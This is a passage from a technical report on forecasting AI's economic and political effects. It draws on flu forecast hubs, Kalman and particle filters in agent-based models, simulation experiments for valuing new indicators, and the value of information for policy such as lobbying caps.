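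Giving more weight to models that have recently done well is less reliable. Frutos and colleagues found that some version of this beat equal weighting in every season, but which version did so varied. Weights based on the previous six weeks improved forecasts that combined the models with a median in 2022–23 and 2023–24, but made forecasts worse in 2024–25. A new hub for AI's effects would have even less history for choosing weights.

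### Mechanistic and statistical models

Mechanistic models, which represent how infections spread, have not consistently beaten statistical ones, which extrapolate patterns in the data. In FluSight's 2021–22 season, a statistical model came first with a relative error of 0.74, while one mechanistic model did slightly worse than the no-change forecast. In 2022–23, that mechanistic model came first with 0.61, and the statistical model came second with 0.67. The worst model that season was also mechanistic, with 1.88. The best COVID-19 models also included both kinds.

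Shaman's group at Columbia University submitted a combination of models to FluSight. The combination's error was 8% higher than the no-change forecast's in 2021–22 and 17% lower in 2022–23. A filter that estimates couplings therefore might not forecast better than a simple trend. Unlike a trend, it could address policy questions, such as what would happen if a law weakened one link.

### Registering forecasts of AI's effects

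Forecasters could start a small hub for AI's effects with indicators that already exist. Each indicator needs an exact definition, because otherwise people could dispute the result or later choose the definition that makes their forecasts look best.

| Target | Definition to fix in advance | No-change forecast | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next labor share | Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfarm businesses, first release | 53.0%, the first release for the third quarter of 2026 | Revisions of about 0.3 points |
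| Next lobbying total | Federal filings by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, as they stand on a set date | About $7.5 million, the third-quarter total | Late or amended filings |
| Next survey result | Share of adults who get news from AI chatbots, with the same question and sampling method | The previous year's result | Changes in wording, responses written by AI |

The deadline should fall before the first relevant figure is published. Each team would submit its forecast as quantiles and archive its code, settings and the versions of the data it used. Recording the data version matters more here than for influenza, where 83% of the revisions to state hospital admissions in 2022–23 changed the count by fewer than ten. The hub could score forecasts of the labor share against both the first release and the version available a year later, to separate errors in predicting the economy from errors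 in predicting revisions.

The no-change forecast is a reasonable baseline for the labor share, but it is too easy to beat for lobbying spending, which has been rising steeply. A second baseline should assume that the recent growth rate continues. Scoring forecasts on the logarithm of spending would also stop a few large totals from dominating the results.

Forecasts have to be published in advance because tests on past data can overstate a model's accuracy even when its developers are careful. *Generative diffusion models* describes Influpaint, which adapts a technique from AI image generation to influenza forecasting. In a retrospective test on the 2023–24 season, the finished model ranked 5th of 32. The version its developers submitted during that season had ranked 24th of 27. They later improved the model, so both results can be correct, but only the 24th-place rank reflects the forecasts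 a public health official would have received at the time.

Learning from the scores could take years. FluSight's 2022–23 evaluation covered 52 places, four horizons and 30 weeks, or 6,240 possible forecasts per model, though many of their errors were related. The three AI targets would produce only nine outcomes a year. If a model had 20% less error than the baseline on average, and the difference had a standard deviation of 60% of the baseline's error, its advantage would reach twice its standard error after about 36 independent outcomes, or four years. Coverage is also hard to check. If a model's 95% intervals really contained only 80% of outcomes, there would still be a 13% chance that all nine outcomes in the first year fell inside them. Adding states and occupations would help, as long as analysts allow for shocks that affect all of them.

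Next-quarter forecasts also provide little information about the couplings, because a feedback loop that fades and one that grows take years to diverge. Teams should also register forecasts one, two and five years ahead, even though few of these can be checked soon. Some should be conditional on policy, such as forecasts of lobbying with and without a spending cap. The COVID-19 hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible policy, but most teams assumed a particular course of policy, so a hub for AI's effects should ask teams to state their assumptions.

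### Influenza comes back every year

Shaman and colleagues could estimate how far to trust a forecast because they had data from seven earlier seasons in 115 cities. For example, they could check how often forecasts with a given spread had been right when the predicted peak was five weeks away. They left out 2008–09 and 2009–10, which included a pandemic, because they wanted to study ordinary seasons. The move to an economy that needs much less human labor would happen once, so there are no earlier cases to use in calibrating a forecast of how it ends.

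COVID-19 is a closer comparison because it was new, although it too came in several waves and reached the states at different times. Only two of the teams that Cramer and colleagues evaluated made forecasts 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that range were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The largest part of the increase came from predicting too few deaths, because the models had not allowed enough for another rise. A hub for AI's effects could score well for years while the labor share moved by a few tenths of a percentage point, and still give too little probability to a much larger fall.

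## Trials on social and economic data

A few researchers have applied flu forecasters' filters to wealth, government policy and opinions, where human behavior drives the whole process. Most used **agent-based models**, which simulate many people, firms or countries that each follow their own rules. A segregated city or a market crash can emerge from these rules without anyone writing an equation for it.

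*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, a review by Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), separates three tasks. Calibration sets the fixed parameters, initialization gives the agents their starting values, and data assimilation estimates how hidden quantities change over time. Under this division, estimating a constant coupling counts as calibration, which researchers often finish before the filter starts. The review calls the literature on assimilation "not yet mature enough for general guidelines" and offers only the conjecture that filters work best when the available data are aggregates.

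### A closer fit to US wealth data

*Agent-based models of the United States wealth distribution with Ensemble Kalman Filter* (Oswald, Suchak and Malleson, 2025) describes the most detailed economic trial, which used two models with 100 agents each. In the first, the economy grows by 3% a year, and agents receive the growth in small portions. An agent's chance of receiving a portion is proportional to its wealth raised to the power 1.3, so an agent with ten times another's wealth is about 20 times as likely to receive it. In the second, agents trade with their neighbors in a network. Better-connected agents are more likely to win a trade, and agents who lose become more cautious.

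The data were monthly estimates of the wealth of the top 1%, the next 9%, the middle 40% and the bottom 50% from 1990 to 2022. An ensemble Kalman filter with 100 members updated the agents' wealth every 20 months. The filter reduced the total error in the four groups' shares by about 20–50% in the first model and 20–40% in the second, compared with running the same models without it.

These percentages don't measure forecasting skill, because the researchers compared the estimates with the same data that the filter had used. If a model estimates the top 1%'s share at 25% and the observed share is 35% (an invented example), a filter with a gain of 0.9 moves the estimate to 34%, which cuts the error by 90% however bad the model is. Between updates the models ran freely, which is closer to a forecast, but the benchmark was a model that had received no data since January 1990. Carrying forward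 the latest observed shares would have been a harder benchmark. In a separate experiment, the error rose by about 0.5% for every 1% increase in the time between updates, so doubling the interval raised it by roughly 40%. Oswald and colleagues leave out-of-sample forecasts to future work.

The filter also did not change the models' causal rules. The first update, in September 1991, raised the top 1%'s share and lowered the bottom half's in both models. A filter that treated the exponent of 1.3 as unknown could have used that correction to revise its value, but this one kept the rules that had caused the error. The problem was worst in the second model, whose steady state is some way from the data. After each correction, the agents' wealth tended to drift back towards that steady state.

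The published errors in the wealth data are around 5%, but the researchers assumed 50% in the main experiment, a hundredfold increase in the variance, to stop the ensemble from collapsing. The ensemble's spread is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of uncertainty, because it reflects this assumption as well as the data.

Aggregate data also provide little information about individuals. The paper illustrates the method with one rich agent and two poor ones, where the filter observes only the poor agents' average wealth. In the three ensemble members, one poor agent has 10, 15 or 5, while the other always has 5. Because the second agent's wealth never varies, its covariance with the average is zero, and the filter would assign the whole correction to the first, although nothing in the data favors either agent.

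### Lockdowns in March 2020

*An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (Oswald, Suchak and Malleson, 2023) is the trial that comes closest to assimilating data on political behavior. The agents in its model are 164 countries, and school closures represent lockdowns. About 8% of countries had strict COVID-19 measures on 1 March 2020, and more than 90% did by the end of the month.

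Each country in the model is compared with the 18 most similar countries already in lockdown, based on income, democracy and location. If they are similar enough on average, it locks down too. A country can also lock down independently, typically with a probability of about 1% a day. The researchers chose these parameters to fit the actual spread of lockdowns that month, then kept them fixed. A particle filter with 1,000 particles compared the model with the data every five days.

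The benchmark was again the model without a filter. The filter reduced the squared error in the share of countries in lockdown by nearly 75% at best, by 10–40% during the critical phase from 10 to 20 March, and by roughly 30% over the whole month. But it barely improved the estimates of which countries were in lockdown. During the critical phase, the model without a filter classified only slightly more than half of the countries correctly at its worst. Resampling could not fix this because it only selects among the histories that the model produces, and none of them was much better than average.

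The weights also rose unusually slowly with accuracy. The filter weighted each particle by the square of the share of countries it had right, so a particle with 60% right counted 1.44 times as much as one with 50% right. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio would be about 770 if each country were an independent observation that a particle gets right 60% of the time. Smaller ratios help to prevent weight collapse, but the resulting ranges are not posterior probabilities.

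The good fit does not show that governments copied one another, because they were all reacting to the same pandemic and the model leaves out case numbers.

### Estimating hidden opinions

Simulated data allow a stricter test because the researchers know the true state. Kolic, Monti and colleagues simulated 100 people with opinions between 0 and 1 (*Comparing Data Assimilation and Likelihood-Based Inference on Latent State Estimation*, 2025, revised April 2026). At each step, each person's opinion moved slightly towards all the opinions within a fixed distance of it, called the confidence bound. A bound of 0.2 produced polarised groups, and 0.3 produced consensus.

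An observer sees who interacts with whom but not what they think. The researchers gave the first 250 of 1,000 steps to an ensemble Kalman filter and to a likelihood-based method, which searches for the starting opinions that make the observed interactions most probable. The table shows the average errors in the polarised runs:

| Quantity | Ensemble filter | Likelihood method |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's opinion at step 250 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
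| Forecast of whether each pair interacts | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Forecast of each person's number of interactions (rescaled) | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The filter provided very little information about individuals. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for everyone would give an average error of 0.25. Forecasting a 50% chance of interaction for every pair would give an error of 0.50, barely worse than the filter's.

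The filter did much better on the population as a whole. In the polarised runs, the two methods were practically tied when the researchers compared only the distributions of opinions, ignoring who held which, and both roughly followed the total number of interactions. In the consensus runs, only the likelihood method forecast that total accurately, so Kolic and colleagues are too generous to the filter when they conclude that the methods perform comparably on aggregates.

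A drawback of the likelihood method is that someone has to derive a formula for the probability of the observations under each new model, whereas the ensemble filter only requires running the model.

### When the states hide a wrong parameter

Kolic and colleagues also gave both methods the wrong confidence bound. When the true bound was 0.3 and the assumed one 0.2, the likelihood method inferred that people's opinions were closer together than they really were. For example, two people whose opinions are 0.27 apart interact under the true bound but should not under the assumed one. Placing them 0.18 apart makes their interaction consistent with the assumed bound.

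In the model, each person's opinion moves in proportion to the differences between opinions, so multiplying all the differences and the bound by two-thirds leaves all current and future interactions unchanged. The interactions therefore determine only the ratio of each difference to the bound. The average error in the opinions was still 0.09, so the mistake didn't show up even in this measure, which nobody could have calculated with real data.

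This is the reverse of parameter compensation: the state estimates shifted to compensate for a wrong parameter value. The researchers describe it only for the likelihood method, but the problem comes from the model and the data. Similarly, if an analyst fixed *b* at half its true value in the illustrative three-variable model, a filter could compensate by doubling its estimates of both displacement and *a*, unless an indicator with a known scale constrained displacement. The growth factor would be unaffected, but the estimates would mislead a government about which link to weaken.

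### Estimating a causal effect

One study did estimate a causal effect from real social data. Boehl and Fischer (2017), in *Can Taxation Predict US Top-Wealth Share Dynamics?*, modelled how capital gains taxes affect the wealth share of the richest 1% of Americans. Their equation is

sₜ = ρₜsₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρₜ)s*(τₜ) + εₜ

Here s is the share, τ the tax rate and s* the share that would eventually result if that rate never changed. Each year the share moves a fraction 1 − ρ of the way to s*, and a random shock ε also shifts it. A single parameter, γ, determines both s* and ρ for any tax rate. It reflects how much investors disagree about future returns, relative to how risky the returns are.

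The researchers used a Kalman filter to calculate the likelihood of the wealth data from 1954 onwards for different values of γ, and the likelihood was highest at γ = 0.3523. By their formulas, the top 1% would eventually hold about 43% of wealth at a tax rate of 15% and 25% at a rate of 28%. If their share were 35% now, it would rise by about 0.4 percentage points a year at the lower rate and fall by about 0.6 at the higher one. The typical yearly shock, 0.97 points, is larger than either change.

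This is close to what an analyst would want to know about AI firms' influence, but the model takes tax rates as given, so wealth can't affect politics in the model. If rich people used their growing wealth to lobby for lower taxes, the data would show a similar pattern, and the filter would attribute all of it to the effect of taxes on wealth. The fitted values of γ also suggest structural error. In theory, one value should fit every top group, but the researchers needed 0.37 for the top 1%, 0.33 for the top 0.1% and 0.30 for the top 0.01%.

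The researchers tested the model by estimating it on data up to 1998 and simulating the following years. It missed a spike in the top share after 2000, around the dot-com bubble, but its median was close to the data from the mid-2000s. The simulation used the actual later tax rates, which nobody knew in 1998, and they did not compare it with a forecast of no change.

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona recommend feeding observed series into a model when they are available, which leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. However, an observed series can't respond to the rest of the model, so feeding in AI firms' lobbying as data would remove the feedback that the analyst wants to measure.

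Other researchers have updated states and parameters together. Cocucci, Pulido and colleagues (2021), in *Inference in Epidemiological Agent-Based Models Using Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation*, did this with an ensemble Kalman filter and an agent-based model of COVID-19, first on simulated data and then on daily reports from Buenos Aires. Sawada and Hanazaki (2020), in *Socio-hydrological data assimilation*, applied a particle filter to a model of the feedback between floods and society. According to *Forecasting human-water interactions*, they tested it on real data as well as in an idealised experiment. In both studies, the true parameter values for the real data are unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them.

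Work on these methods continues. *Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (2026) deals with epidemics, and *Online Regime-aware Calibration for Black-box Social Simulators via Posterior-assisted Evolutionary Dynamic Optimization* (2026) deals with calibrating social models while conditions change.

### States, forecasts and couplings

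The record is best for current states and worst for couplings:

| Subject | Current state | Forecasts | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wealth | Group shares closer to the data | Untested, except between updates | Fixed |
| Lockdowns | Total closer to the data, individual countries hardly | Untested, except between updates | Fixed |
| Simulated opinions | Distribution roughly right, individuals wrong | Total roughly right in polarised runs only | Fixed, at a false value in some runs |
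| Taxes and top wealth | Share close to the data | One test, which used later tax rates | One effect estimated, with its direction assumed |

In all four studies, the filter could track an aggregate. None of the three that used real data showed that a filter could forecast better than a simple benchmark, and nobody has independently confirmed the one estimated effect. None of the four studies used data on AI adoption.

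Agent-based models have sometimes forecast well without a filter. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe one that, before the official figures came out, predicted the United Kingdom's recession in the second quarter of 2020 more accurately than most institutions. They attribute its accuracy to careful initialization with real data. Another model, which represented Austria's population with 8.8 million agents, forecast about as well as standard economic models. Any filter for AI's effects should therefore have to beat the same model run with good starting values and no later updates.

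Researchers could run a better test on existing data. The monthly wealth series starts in 1976, which gives nine separate five-year periods up to 2022. They could use a filter to estimate the exponent in the first wealth model along with the agents' wealth, stop it at the start of each period, and compare its forecasts with a forecast that wealth shares stay the same. If the estimated exponent didn't improve the forecasts, they would have little reason to trust a coupling estimated in the same way from a dozen years of data on AI.

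## Simulating the value of new indicators

Better indicators of AI's effects would take money and years to set up, so it helps to know in advance how much they would teach. Meteorologists have the same problem when a space agency proposes a new satellite. They test the satellite's data in a simulation before anyone builds it, which they call an **observing system simulation experiment**. Hoffman and Atlas (2016), in *Future Observing System Simulation Experiments*, describe the steps:

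1. Run one model for a long period and treat the result as the true weather. This is the "nature run".
2. Calculate what every instrument, including the proposed one, would have recorded in that weather, and add realistic errors.
3. Assimilate these artificial observations into a different model, once with the new instrument and once without it.
4. Compare both sets of estimates and forecasts with the nature run.

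The real atmosphere offers no such comparison, because nobody knows its exact state.

In many early experiments, before the 1980s, the same model produced both the nature run and the forecasts. These "identical twin" experiments usually overstated the value of new instruments. A forecasting model that uses the same equations as the nature run has no structural error, so once observations have corrected its starting point, its forecasts stay close to the truth for longer than real forecasts would. Ideally, the two models differ about as much as a forecasting model differs from the real atmosphere.

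Researchers can check the whole setup against instruments that already exist. They withhold one instrument's data from the real forecasting system, measure how much the forecasts deteriorate, and repeat the test in the simulation. If withholding weather balloons degrades the forecasts twice as much in the simulation as in reality, they can halve the simulated benefit of the new instrument. They can also adjust the artificial errors until the innovations vary as much as real ones. Hoffman and Atlas warn that matching the average innovation is riskier, because the average may reflect a bias in the forecasting model rather than in the instrument.

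The results also depend on the assimilation system, as *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) points out, so they don't predict what a future system could do with the same data. For example, one satellite instrument measured 2,378 channels of infrared radiation, but the US global forecasting system used only 145.

### A wind satellite before and after launch

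Researchers ran such an experiment for the European satellite Aeolus, which measured winds with a laser, long before its launch in 2018. In *ADM-Aeolus Doppler wind lidar Observing System Simulation Experiment*, Stoffelen, Marseille and colleagues (2006) took their nature run from an early-1990s version of ECMWF's weather model and assimilated the artificial data into the 1999 version. Over 15 days, the simulated Aeolus data reduced the average error in northern hemisphere winds at a height of about 5.5 kilometers from 3.33 to 3.06 meters per second. Fourteen of the 15 four-day forecasts for the hemisphere improved.

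In the southern hemisphere, the error fell by 32% instead of 8%, but Stoffelen and colleagues did not consider that result realistic. Their simulation left out much of the existing satellite data, which matter most there, so it overstated how much Aeolus would add. A simulation of a new AI indicator would also exaggerate the indicator's value if it left out the labor share or the lobbying filings.

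The two model versions came from the same institution, so they could have had similar flaws. The researchers compared the simulated innovations with ECMWF's real ones and found them similar enough, although the simulated ones were somewhat smaller for weather-balloon winds (3.2 meters per second, compared with 3.7).

Aeolus did improve real forecasts. Rennie and Isaksen (2024), in *The NWP impact of Aeolus Level-2B winds at ECMWF*, report that in its best period Aeolus reduced errors in the tropics and polar regions by 0.5–2% in forecasts up to three or four days ahead, while providing less than 0.5% of the observations. The simulated percentages measure something different, so comparing the two can't show whether the simulation got the size of the benefit right.

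However, the simulation was too optimistic about the instrument, because it assumed that the errors averaged zero and that the filter was given their exact size. In orbit, the random errors were larger than expected, and at one point the bias in one type of wind measurement drifted by about 1 meter per second a month. A large part of the bias came from temperature differences across the telescope's mirror, and the benefit depended strongly on correcting the bias. Errors in social indicators are even less likely to average zero, so a simulation of a new indicator should include biases that drift.

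### One better indicator or ten regions

The three-variable model, whose numbers are all illustrative, allows a simple version of this comparison. As before, *b* is the coupling from displacement to influence, its prior is 0.10 ± 0.03, and displacement is 1. The table shows the standard deviation of *b* after one year of different data:

| Data | Standard deviation of *b* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.030 |
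| The existing indicator of influence, with an error of 0.05 | 0.027 |
| The same indicator with half the error | 0.025 |
| A perfect indicator | 0.024 |
| The existing indicator in ten regions | 0.017 |

Even a perfect indicator helps little, because process noise would still move influence by 0.04 a year for reasons unrelated to *b*. Ten regions do much better because both the process noise and the observation errors partly average out. But that calculation requires all regions to have the same coupling and their noise to be independent. Here is what happens when those conditions fail:

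| Ten regions for one year | Standard deviation of *b* |
|---|---|
| Same coupling, independent noise | 0.017 |
| Couplings differ between regions, with a standard deviation of 0.03 | 0.018 |
| Process noise is identical in every region | 0.025 |
| Identical process noise, but displacement is 0.5 in five regions and 1.5 in the other five | 0.019 |

Differences between regions' couplings do little harm if the goal is to estimate the average coupling and the regions with data are typical. They matter more if a government wants to know its own region's coupling, or if data exist only for regions where AI firms are unusually active.

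Noise shared across regions is more damaging than independent noise. A federal court ruling, for instance, could raise AI firms' influence in every state at once, and averaging readings from ten states would not remove that effect. An analyst can cancel the shared shock by comparing regions with very different levels of displacement.

The figure of 0.017 is also hard to achieve within a single country. If a country's influence index is the average of ten regions with independent noise of 0.04 each, the national noise should be only about 0.013. National noise of 0.04 means the regions share their shocks or each has independent noise of about 0.13. In both cases, ten regions with equal displacement give 0.025. Ten separate countries might each be as steady as the model assumes, but are less likely to have the same coupling.

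All these calculations are identical twin experiments, which assume that the filter's equations are exactly right. Suppose instead that the nature run includes the omitted trend from the earlier example, which adds 0.02 to influence every year, but the filter's model still leaves it out. With *b* drawn from its prior and the noise independent, the typical error of the ten-region estimate would fall only from 0.022 after one year to 0.020 after five. Four more years of data would therefore improve the estimate very little, whereas in the identical twin experiment they reduce the error from 0.017 to 0.009.

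### Information and decisions

In 1956, Lindley proposed a general way to compare experiments, using the measure of information that Claude Shannon had developed for communication. An experiment's value is the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty, and **Bayesian experimental design** in this form means choosing the experiment with the highest value. For a normal distribution, the gain in bits is

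log₂(standard deviation before / standard deviation after)

so halving the standard deviation provides one bit. Lindley intended the measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge and not to reach decisions. As Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, choices based on such measures usually set costs aside.

A government that pays for an indicator usually wants to make better decisions. The **expected value of sample information** is the average payoff from deciding after seeing the data, minus the payoff from deciding now. If no possible result would change the decision, this value is zero, however much the data reduce uncertainty.

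Suppose a government is considering a cap on lobbying that would be worthwhile only if *b* is above 0.12. Each 0.01 above that point makes the cap worth $1 billion, and each 0.01 below makes it cost $1 billion (all invented). With *b* estimated at 0.10, the government would not adopt the cap. New data would change its mind only by raising the estimate above 0.12. Before the data arrive, the possible new estimates have a standard deviation of

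s = √(variance before − variance after)

The expected value is then

k × s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = 0.02 / s

Here k is $100 billion per unit of *b*, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For the existing indicator, s is 0.0127. The chance that the decision changes is 5.8%, and the average gain if it does is about $545 million, so the indicator is worth about $32 million.

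| One year of data | Information about *b* | Chance of changing the decision | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing indicator | 0.14 bits | 6% | $32 million |
| Half the error | 0.25 bits | 11% | $83 million |
| Perfect indicator | 0.32 bits | 13% | $121 million |
| Ten regions, ideal conditions | 0.84 bits | 21% | $297 million |
| Ten regions, identical process noise | 0.29 bits | 12% | $103 million |

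The two ways of ranking the data agree for this decision, but they can disagree when the indicators concern different decisions. Suppose the government also plans a rule on AI-generated media that is worthwhile unless *c*, the coupling from influence to reliance, is below 0.04. If *c* has the same prior as *b* and the stakes are the same, ideal ten-region data on *c* would again provide 0.84 bits. But they would have less than a 1% chance of changing the decision and would be worth only about $7 million. The existing indicator for *b* provides a sixth of the information but is worth almost five times as much.

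In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot argues that measures of information based on a decision maker's goals are less distinct than they seem from measures that leave those goals out. A general measure is still useful when nobody knows which decisions the data will inform. But when choosing between expensive surveys, it is better to specify the decisions first.

### Proposals for new data

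Most recent US proposals concern work. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) finds that the Census Bureau asks firms about AI and holds records of individual workers' pay, but has not linked the two. The pay records become available after four to six months and don't include workers' occupations. The frequent business survey asks only whether a firm uses AI, not how much.

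Several bills would improve this. The AI DATA Act, a U.S. Senate bill from June 2026, would have the business survey cover hiring, separations and job openings as well as AI adoption. The *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), another Senate bill, would let AI providers and their business customers submit aggregated data voluntarily. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, but a participant's first submission would include the previous two years, so analysts would not have to wait for a baseline. But companies with embarrassing figures could decline to take part. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

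Agencies have also begun to act without new laws. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to ask about AI in its time-use survey for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). The survey would link people's use of AI to a 24-hour diary that includes leisure and education as well as work. In July, the Bureau still needed clearance for the questions. Two years of answers would show only one year-to-year change, and the Bureau interviews each person only once.

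A proposal from the Foundation for American Innovation, *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*, would add three monthly questions to the Current Population Survey, the source of the unemployment rate. The survey covers about 60,000 households and returns to the same addresses over 16 months, so researchers could see whether people who use AI at work later lose their jobs.

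The Census Bureau already asks households about AI. Its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks. None of these proposals would measure whether people accept AI answers about politics without checking them, which matters most for *c*. They also don't cover lobbying or the use of AI in government decisions.

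### Choosing among the candidates

An agency or research group could compare candidates as follows:

1. Name the decisions and the value of each coupling at which the better option changes.
2. Build several nature runs with richer equations than the filter uses, including some with omitted trends, drifting couplings and all six links between the economy, politics and culture.
3. Simulate the existing indicators and each candidate, with revisions, delays and biases.
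4. Run the filter with and without each candidate, and record how often the decision changes and how much is gained or lost.
5. Withhold an existing indicator from the real data and from the simulation, and compare the damage to the forecasts.
6. Subtract each candidate's cost, and test combinations, because two indicators with the same errors are worth less together than separately.

The fifth step will be imprecise with only a dozen yearly observations, and it can test only forecasts of indicators, because the true couplings are unknown.

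| Candidate | What it would inform | Cost and delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated panel on AI use for information | *c* | New interviews; at least two waves before it shows a change | People drop out, and some may use AI to answer |
| Linked firm data on AI use and pay | *a*, from reliance to displacement | No new interviews if the Census Bureau links existing records; four to six months' delay | A firm's gain may be its rivals' loss |
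| Standardised lobbying records | *b* | Companies already file reports, but new definitions need new laws | Spending may move to undisclosed channels |
| Audits of AI use in government decisions | Dependence of the state on AI | Access to agencies and staff time for each audit | The three-variable model has no such quantity |

A panel is expensive but measures change efficiently. If a person's answers in successive years have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), interviewing the same people twice measures the change as precisely as interviewing two separate samples, each five times as large. The Census Bureau's household survey takes about 54,000 hours of respondents' time a year, with 13,564 respondents spending 20 minutes each per round, according to the *High Frequency Surveys Program/Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* notice (2026). The *Annual Business Survey* (2026) takes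 230,000 firms 77 minutes each, or about 295,000 hours.

Linking the firm and pay records should therefore come first. This requires no new interviews and provides thousands of comparisons, but these can mislead. If a firm that adopts AI grows from 100 to 105 employees by taking customers from a rival that shrinks from 100 to 90, comparing the two suggests that AI creates jobs, although total employment has fallen by five. Analysts should therefore also compare whole industries or regions.

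The ten-region calculation suggests that making state lobbying records comparable would be more useful than perfecting the federal ones, especially for states with very different levels of displacement. The nature run should include companies that react to disclosure rules by moving their money. Hoffman and Atlas expect meteorologists to face a similar complication if they start using reports from phones and social media.

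Audits are the hardest to value. An auditor could plant 100 faulty AI recommendations and count how many of them officials approve. If officials approved 20, the standard error would be four percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish careful review from routine approval. But a simulation based on the three-variable model would give audits a value of zero, because the model leaves out the state's own dependence on AI. Estimating their value requires a model that includes this dependence.

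Delay can cancel much of an indicator's advantage. Suppose a government will decide on the lobbying cap in five years. With the existing indicator, the standard deviation of *b* would be 0.021 by then. Halving the indicator's error immediately would reduce this to 0.017, but doing so four years later would reduce it only to 0.020. A modest question added to a survey next year may therefore be worth more than an ideal survey that starts shortly before the decision.

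## Deciding when to act while still learning

The clearest evidence of a feedback loop's strength is its growth, so a government that waits for proof will also wait through some of the harm. In the illustrative three-variable model, loops with growth factors of 1.02 and 0.98 differ by only 0.20 after five years and 0.40 after ten. Suppose an analyst knows the starting level and knows that the factor is one of these two values, then picks the more likely one from the latest reading of one index, with an observation error of 0.05. The analyst would choose wrongly about 38% of the time after one year, 14% after five and 3% after ten.

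Suppose also that the harm becomes irreversible once an index reaches 1.3. The table compares the time the index takes to reach 1.3 with the time it takes for a clear signal to appear. A signal counts as clear when the average reading is at least two standard deviations above the average for a loop that neither grows nor fades.

| Growth factor | Years until the index reaches 1.3 | First yearly reading with a clear signal | Years left to act |
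|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 13.2 | Year 10 | 3.2 |
| 1.05 | 5.4 | Year 4 | 1.4 |
| 1.10 | 2.8 | Year 2 | 0.8 |

Fast loops are easy to detect but leave almost no time to respond. At 1.10, the government would have about nine months, and many laws take longer than that. Slow loops leave more time, but detecting them uses up most of it.

### Irreversible or only costly to reverse

A change is irreversible if people cannot restore the earlier situation within a period that matters to them. If they can restore it, but only with effort or expense, the change is merely hard to reverse. Many social changes lie between these cases because of **hysteresis**, meaning that removing the cause of a change is not enough to undo it.

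In the delegation model of Park and colleagues, the state in which people have lost all skill and delegate everything is stable at any level of AI capability, so making the AI worse again would not bring the skills back. People would have to cut delegation directly. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, recovery then takes 28 to 78 time units, depending on how much capacity to relearn people have left. The loss in this model is hard to reverse, but it becomes irreversible only if people can no longer stop delegating.

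Early measures can keep reversal possible. In simulations with AI capability at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their long-run capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40% raised it to 0.53.

Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, describe a case in which the responding institution gets weaker. Honest taxpayers fund the tax agency that catches evaders. As evasion spreads, revenue falls, the agency catches fewer people, and evasion becomes more attractive. With a fine of 30 years' tax, keeping a compliant society compliant takes 2.3% of its common wealth, while rescuing one where evasion has taken over takes 3.6%. At the rates they assume, a rescue never requires enforcement more than 2.78 times as strong as prevention does, but it can be very slow. With a budget 1% above the minimum, halving evasion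 would take about 490 years, and with one 10% above it, about 120.

Hysteresis appears in this model only when the tax base pays for fines or education, which change people's incentives. It disappears if the agency receives a fixed sum instead of a share of revenue, though Meacci and colleagues warn that this result depends on dividing people into only payers and evaders. A state that relies on wage taxes might weaken similarly as labor's share of income falls, which is a reason to secure a regulator's budget early.

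### Actions that also produce information

A government's actions affect how much it learns, so it can do more than wait for data. In 1960, the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum pointed out that anyone steering an uncertain system has to both move it towards a goal and find out how it responds. He called this **dual control**. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the difficulty as finding the right mix of probing, which improves the estimates, and caution, which keeps the system stable.

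A passive learner updates its estimates from whatever data arrive and chooses each action for its direct effect. An active learner also counts the value of the information that an action will produce. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) compared five methods on a system with two decisions and an unknown response to each action. In one case the best guess was that actions had no effect. Four of the methods therefore did nothing at first and learned nothing, and their average loss was 24.1. The best first action would have reduced the loss to 17.6. In the other six cases, the need to act less forcefully because the response was uncertain outweighed the benefit of experimenting.

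Whether an action affects what the analyst learns depends on the model. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), an action has no dual effect if the uncertainty remaining after the observations is the same whatever the action was. This is true of the three-variable model when the analyst knows the couplings. When *b*, the coupling from displacement to influence, is unknown, the information each reading gives about it grows with the square of displacement. Five yearly readings would reduce the standard deviation of *b* from 0.030 to 0.021 with displacement at 1, but only to 0.027 if a law had halved displacement. A protective law can therefore slow learning about whether it was needed. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021) study a similar interaction in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, since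 cooling the Earth artificially would change what people learn about the climate.

Ecologists have tried active learning on real policies under the name **adaptive management**, which treats a policy as a deliberate large-scale experiment. In 1976, Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn proposed reducing salmon fishing on the Fraser River in Canada to test whether the stocks would recover to much higher levels. Government biologists offered instead to change the number of spawning fish at one or a few sites. Walters and Hilborn objected that such a small test could not show whether growing stocks would recolonise abandoned sites. They had seen pink salmon do this. A few thousand spawned in an upriver tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river. A trial of AI in one town could mislead for a similar reason. People who lose their jobs during the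 trial can look for work in the next town, but they can't do that if every town adopts AI at once.

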